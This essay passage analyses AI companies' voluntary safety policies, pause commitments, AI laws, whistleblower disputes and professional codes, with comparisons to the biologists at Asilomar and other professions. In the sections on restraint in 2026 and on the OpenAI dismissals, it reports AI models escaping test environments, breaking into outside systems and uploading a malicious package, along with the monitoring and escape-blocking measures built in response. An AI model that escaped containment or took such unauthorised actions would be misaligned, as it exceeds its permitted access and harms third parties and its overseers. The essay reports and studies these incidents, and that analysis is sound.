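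Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many readers supposed. A footnote in the 2023 version of its policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added a similar exception to its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, which lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first announce the adjustment publicly and determine for itself that the risks have really changed and that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

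Anthropic's older policy started from strict safeguards and let the company relax them if rivals were lax. The new one starts from weaker safeguards, which the company will strengthen if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Critics such as thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic had let people think the pause promise was binding. Some of the people misled had judged the company by that promise. Members of a profession can also wrongly think their own code is binding, as with the PRSA pledge, which still mentions losing membership.

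### When Anthropic must still delay

Anthropic's current policy promises to delay in two cases. The first is when Anthropic is about to develop a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its own research staff or double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risks are contained. Anthropic must then match those competitors' safeguards, and delay until it can.

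Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom and says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A lead that short would seldom give Anthropic clear evidence that nobody else was about to catch up. One reckless competitor, in any country, is enough to cancel the other promise.

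The policy leaves Anthropic free to pause in other cases, as an April 2026 revision made explicit. This adds no constraint, because a company is always free to pause.

The rest of the policy mostly commits Anthropic to publish things. Its risk reports cover models it uses internally as well as those it sells. They also explain why the company decided to go ahead, which Williams and Freund say no other leading company does in a structured way. A company that must explain its decision publicly may think harder before going ahead. But Williams and Freund found the reports broadly consistent with what companies must give officials under Californian law and the European Union's code of practice, so part of their content would have existed anyway.

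Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information a safety researcher would consider important. Company officials normally decide whether both conditions are met, although the trust, which also helps choose Anthropic's directors, can ask for a review. Williams and Freund describe this as the company "grading its own homework". Chemical companies also assessed their own compliance in the first years of Responsible Care.

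One of Anthropic's public goals was to build, by January 2027, an automated system that could find ways round its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for finding them through its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing the system with bounties run between April and September. The work is useful and was finished early, but the company had said at the outset that it was moderately confident of succeeding, and it judged the result itself. A goal that a company expects to reach may speed up the work without making the company do anything against its interests.

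### Restraint in 2026

Leading AI companies held back some work in 2026, when their models escaped from test environments and broke into outside systems. In one case, an Anthropic model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software (Gangwar, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that by the beginning of September OpenAI and Anthropic were both pausing some training and releases, but neither was stopping altogether.

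Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's new monitoring tools, which alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and trigger an automatic pause if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test, and it moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April. These measures reduce risks to the public, but they also reduce the companies' own risk of being sued or embarrassed, so C was partly offset, as it was for accident prevention at chemical plants.

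On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the main and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that the company wanted better security for the weights and better alignment, so that the model would reliably behave as intended. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff moved from advancing the models to projects such as alignment. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it paused the general release of new frontier models.

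Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because rivals are so close. If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up half its lead. But the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the 42 days. The two figures are compatible because Anthropic continued smaller-scale research and nothing stopped its competitors. They also support the company's argument that a unilateral pause sets back the company that pauses more than it slows the field.

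Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed the run, though nothing in the policy then in force appears to have required it. The delay is therefore poor evidence that the policy constrains the company, and somewhat better evidence of N, the conviction of the people running it. Anthropic may also have had other motives. The essay also asked for legislation that would bind every leading developer, and a company that has already slowed down is a more persuasive advocate for it. Outsiders can't verify that the delay lasted six weeks, because only Anthropic has seen the training schedule it is measured against.

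Amodei's essay gives a reason to think voluntary restraint can spread. He writes that job candidates often choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become "much more interested" in the practice. If this is right, a company that breaks a promise could lose skilled staff, a serious loss in a business that depends on a small number of researchers. The evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and he has an interest in the claim. The spread of frontier safety policies after 2023 fits his account, but pressure from governments, which asked for those policies in Seoul, could also explain it. The practices that spread most easily may also be those that demand little of a company, such as publishing a policy.

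### Promises with law behind them

Some promises are now backed by law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Breaking the framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. Legislators in both states built on the companies' voluntary policies, so the largest effect of those policies may have been to show lawmakers what they could reasonably demand.

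In Europe, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. A code of practice, written by independent experts under the European Commission, explains how to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. But a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, so refusing achieves little, just as leaving the professional association would achieve little for a psychologist in a state that uses its code for licensing. Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

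The size of the penalty matters. Suppose obeying a safety rule would cause a delay that cost a company $1 billion. A single $1 million fine under California's law would not change its decision even if it were certain to be caught. If the company has annual revenue of $50 billion, the European fine could reach $1.5 billion, which would deter it if the chance of punishment were above 67%. If it earns a fifth of that revenue in Europe and would be shut out of the market for a year, it would lose $10 billion, and a 10% chance of punishment would be enough. The power to close a market is therefore a much stronger threat than the fine, provided companies believe the Commission would use it. IPSO has never used its power to fine newspapers £1 million, which is a reason not to assume that companies will believe this.

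A law that enforces a company's own framework also gives the company a reason to promise less in it. Anthropic keeps its legal obligations in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. It separates them because laws define catastrophic risk differently and it doesn't want to rewrite its policy for each one. With the two separated, breaching the voluntary policy does not necessarily breach the framework that California enforces. The American Bar Association similarly wrote that its Model Rules were not meant to set standards for malpractice suits.

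The law can also discourage companies from making promises together. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

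Public statements in favour of slowing down are very different from the engineers' ban on competitive bidding, and the subscribers would have to show that the companies agreed to slow down. But the suit makes the remedy for high C riskier. Each company says it can't stop alone, and stopping together could be illegal. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safeguards avoids an agreement, since each company decides for itself. It is still a published statement of how the company will respond to its rivals, and antitrust lawyers look closely at such signals. A slowdown required by legislation would remove the problem, and the government reminded the engineers that they too could lobby for a law.

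### Who could catch a breach, and who could stop a model

A company's employees are best placed to notice that it has broken its policy. Anthropic's policy requires it to investigate staff reports of noncompliance, including anonymous ones, protect the people who make them and update its board quarterly. The policy also bars the company from using non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. These rules should raise p. But they can't remove the risk staff take when they go outside the company, and they cover only Anthropic. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 in a dispute over how they had handled sensitive information.

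Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures. Like the early audits of chemical companies, the review doesn't examine whether the safeguards work. Embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same kind of access as employees, could do more, and Anthropic has begun working with some. INPO's inspectors had similar access to nuclear plants, but they had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant. Evaluators who can't publish their findings or take them to someone with that kind of power will make violations more likely to be detected, but won't add much to what a company loses if it is caught.

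Government testers are another check. The UK AI Security Institute separately reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. Testers would find it harder to establish that a company had broken a promise to make "a strong argument" for safety than to report how a model behaved, since people can disagree about whether an argument is strong.

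Few outside organizations can stop an AI company from reaching its customers. Training a large model requires computing power, so cloud providers could refuse to supply a developer that ignored its own policy. But Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, and they sell computing power to those companies. Refusing would cost them money as both suppliers and shareholders. All three also develop AI, so a refusal might look like an attempt to damage a competitor.

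Insurers made the fair use Statement effective because distributors wouldn't take a film without a policy. An AI company can release a model without insurance. If a legislature required developers to carry insurance against catastrophic harm, as federal rules do for nuclear reactors, insurers would have a reason to inspect safeguards and charge more for weak ones. But they would struggle to set a price because there is no record of past catastrophes to estimate the risk from.

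Large customers could put more pressure on AI developers than they do. A bank or government department that buys AI for thousands of staff could make an independent audit a condition of the contract, as chemical manufacturers did with their distributors. But a buyer would mainly care about faults that harm it, such as leaked data or an agent that deletes its files. It has little reason to pay more for safeguards that stop a stranger from building a weapon, or to drop a product that works well because the developer skipped a promised test.

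## Codes written by AI researchers and other scientists

Customers, insurers and cloud providers have little reason to stop an AI company, but the researchers who build its models could refuse the work or warn others about it. These researchers need no licence, however, and a few companies employ most of the people who train the largest models. A researchers' code would therefore have to work without the gatekeepers that doctors and film-makers face. Biologists in a similar position once stopped some of their own experiments.

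### Why the biologists' pause held

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider writing guidelines.

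In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to replace the pause with precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments, and to keep a few experiments off limits. The NIH issued similar guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants.

Nobody is known to have broken the pause. It had depth, because laboratories wanted to do the experiments and took them up once the rules allowed. But C, the cost of obeying, was small. Berg was asking for a delay of some months, and a laboratory that waited did not fall behind because its rivals were waiting too. Little money was at stake yet, since Genentech, which turned the technique into a business, was founded only in 1976. Most of the people able to do the experiments depended on public grants, so anyone who broke the pause risked angering the colleagues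 who would review their next application.

The grant condition added a formal sanction. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. He lost some of his federal grants and his post as division head. The guidelines didn't bind companies that took no federal money.

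### The gene-edited twins

In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited human embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had just published his own ethical principles for such work in a journal, which later retracted them because he hadn't disclosed the experiment.

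Chinese investigators found that He Jiankui had raised his own money, evaded supervision and forged the ethics approval. He therefore had no funder to answer to, and the forgery got him past the only remaining check. The temptation to go ahead was also stronger than in 1974. A biologist who waited for Asilomar could do the same experiment a year later, but only one person could be the first to make a gene-edited baby, and the 2015 statement set no date after which anyone might try.

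The norm may have restrained many other scientists, or they may never have wanted to break it. Like the AMA's rule on executions, it could fail if one person broke it. Several American scientists knew something of He Jiankui's plan beforehand and didn't make it public. The heaviest penalty came from the state, when a Chinese court sentenced He in 2019 to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

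### What AI researchers have written

Many AI researchers belong to the ACM, whose code made no significant difference to people's answers in the experiment by McNamara and colleagues. Under the 2018 version, members must report signs of danger in the systems they work on, and may need to "blow the whistle" if their leaders do nothing. The ACM accepts complaints about members and can expel them. But AI companies don't require membership, so a researcher loses little by leaving the ACM. The ACM also has no power over companies, which can't be parties to its code.

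In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers to Asilomar, deliberately echoing the biologists' meeting, and published 23 principles. More than a thousand researchers signed, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Whereas the biologists had matched precautions to particular experiments, the AI researchers agreed on broad aims, such as cooperating to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards", so signatories could seldom have told whether they were in breach. The institute kept only principles that at least 90% of the participants supported, which would have removed most of those that required anyone to give something up.

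Conferences have more influence, because researchers need to publish. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began asking authors to describe the possible harms of their work. A year later it replaced this requirement with a checklist covering matters such as the consent and pay of human participants, the use of other people's data, and safeguards for models that could be misused. Reviewers can refer a paper that raises ethical concerns to ethics specialists.

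In 2020 the organisers rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds. The rules may also have led some authors to change or withhold work they expected to cause trouble. But ethics review happens after the researchers have collected the data and trained the model. The medical editors made researchers register a trial before enrolling any patients, and no AI conference has an equivalent rule for training runs. A company can also release a model without submitting a paper.

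### Letters from inside the companies

Employees have sometimes changed a company's conduct by acting together. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Its conduct changed soon after the protest and at some cost to its business, which is better evidence of constraint than exists for most codes. But Google controlled the principles, and in February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons.

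Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares because he wouldn't sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter on the "right to warn". They asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements, set up anonymous channels for concerns and not retaliate against people who go public when those channels fail. The signatories proposed duties for their employers but none for themselves, so the letter was less a code than a request to make it less risky for employees to follow their consciences.

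In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. Unlike the biologists of 1974, the AI employees did not offer to stop work themselves. Their statement cites the competitive pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. Berg's group could expect a few dozen laboratories to wait for one another, but AI researchers have no comparable assurance about their rivals.

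Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in early September 2026 and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the post went viral. Amodei's first essay calling for a slowdown followed within days, and later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The companies were also disclosing break-ins by their own AI agents at the time, so the resignation was at most one of several pressures.

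### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which was investigating how a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe.

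OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called this a breach of trust. It insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave few details, according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The company had particular reason to worry about secrecy because police had recently arrested one of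 its engineers over the alleged bugging of an executive meeting room.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking the designs to the press and say they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They write that Korbak followed the company's existing policies while OpenAI was still working out the rules for an unprecedented investigation. They say Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents and had told his managers what he was doing. Wang, they write, accidentally opened an executive's email through access she had already asked the IT department to remove, and reported it within minutes.

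The two accounts differ mainly on whether the policies were clear. If they were, OpenAI punished a breach that most employers would punish, but if the company was still writing them, it dismissed people for conduct it had accepted a month earlier. Nobody outside the company has examined the evidence and ruled on it. The question is harder to settle because the messages that disappeared may have included evidence of innocence as well as guilt.

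A professional code wouldn't clearly have protected the three. The ACM code allows members to reveal confidential information that is evidence of a breach of the law or the code, but only to "appropriate authorities". METR had OpenAI's permission to investigate, but it isn't an authority, and neither is a researcher at another non-profit. A profession could mainly have added a hearing before people who don't work for the employer.

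The timing made the dismissals look worse. They came two days after OpenAI signed the White House accord, which commits companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators, as Koch (2026) notes in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with two others who support AI whistleblowers. The dismissals could still affect colleagues after the dispute ends. A safety researcher who sees three colleagues dismissed will raise their estimate of p, the chance of punishment for talking to outsiders, even if OpenAI's account is correct.

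On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman. Constantin reports that they asked him to promise not to dismiss staff for sharing safety information, and gave him until 13 November to answer.

The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but it didn't. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR as one of four outside assessors, along with Goodfire, Transluce and Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to start. OpenAI also published procedures for discussions with employees and for releasing findings, which go some way towards the clear rules the three had asked for. But according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the "employee level"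 access that Altman had promised.

### The law on speaking out

Few American laws protect someone in this position. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worry AI researchers involve nothing illegal. California's SB 53 protects some staff who report a catastrophic risk, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as one of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of eligible employees. The law covers reports to government and to people inside the company who can act on them, so it would not cover a conversation with METR.

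A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 has a lower threshold, a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same protections, extended to contractors. A law like this would reduce what researchers lose by warning the government. It would help less with the OpenAI dispute, because the three say they were doing their jobs and don't claim to be whistleblowers.

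### Should AI research become a profession?

The case for professionalising starts from the fact that one person's refusal has little effect. If a training run needs 30 specialists and the company employs 300 who could do it, the company can staff the run until 271 of them, about 90%, refuse. A shared code could lead more specialists to refuse together, as in Davis's account of engineers. A licence would add a sanction, because specialists who took part against the rules could lose the right to work anywhere. That sanction can be strong. After the psychologists' ban on interrogation work, a general removed psychologists from Guantánamo to protect their licences.

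Staff at Google DeepMind in Britain are trying a union instead. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that on 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to trigger a ballot covering about 1,000 employees, many of whom object to military contracts. DeepMind says it has acted in good faith throughout. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) puts the number at 1,200 and says the organisers want the right to refuse some projects on ethical grounds. Under British law, a union that wins recognition this way can make an employer negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, so DeepMind could decline to discuss anything else. Unions are also rare among tech workers, and KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) describes Silicon Valley's office staff as largely detached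 from organised labour.

Opponents of a licence can point to the optometrists, whose rules kept prices up. Large AI companies could easily pay for their staff to qualify, but students, academics and volunteers who publish free models might not be able to afford it. The most experienced researchers would probably write the examination, and many of them own shares in the leading companies. Those who do would have a financial interest in making entry difficult and in setting rules that their employers already meet.

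A licence would also bind only individuals, but companies decide what to train. When the psychiatrists' rules were too strict for the Defense Department, it turned to psychologists. An AI company could similarly give work that licensed engineers refused to unlicensed ones, or to an office in another country. A law could prevent the first option by requiring a licensed person to approve each large training run, but the legislature would then be regulating the company and could set the safety rules itself.

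Licensing only the people who check AI systems would avoid some of these problems. Lau and colleagues report that California passed laws in September 2026 to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. Few people would face a new barrier, and an evaluator who approved a dangerous model could lose a certificate she needs to earn a living. But she would still depend on the company to give her access and to keep hiring her after an unwelcome report.

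Researchers' power to refuse may also be temporary, because it depends on companies being unable to replace them. *Pacing the Frontier* reports that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right, the company in the example might need only five specialists instead of 30, and could then go ahead unless at least 296 of the 300 refused.
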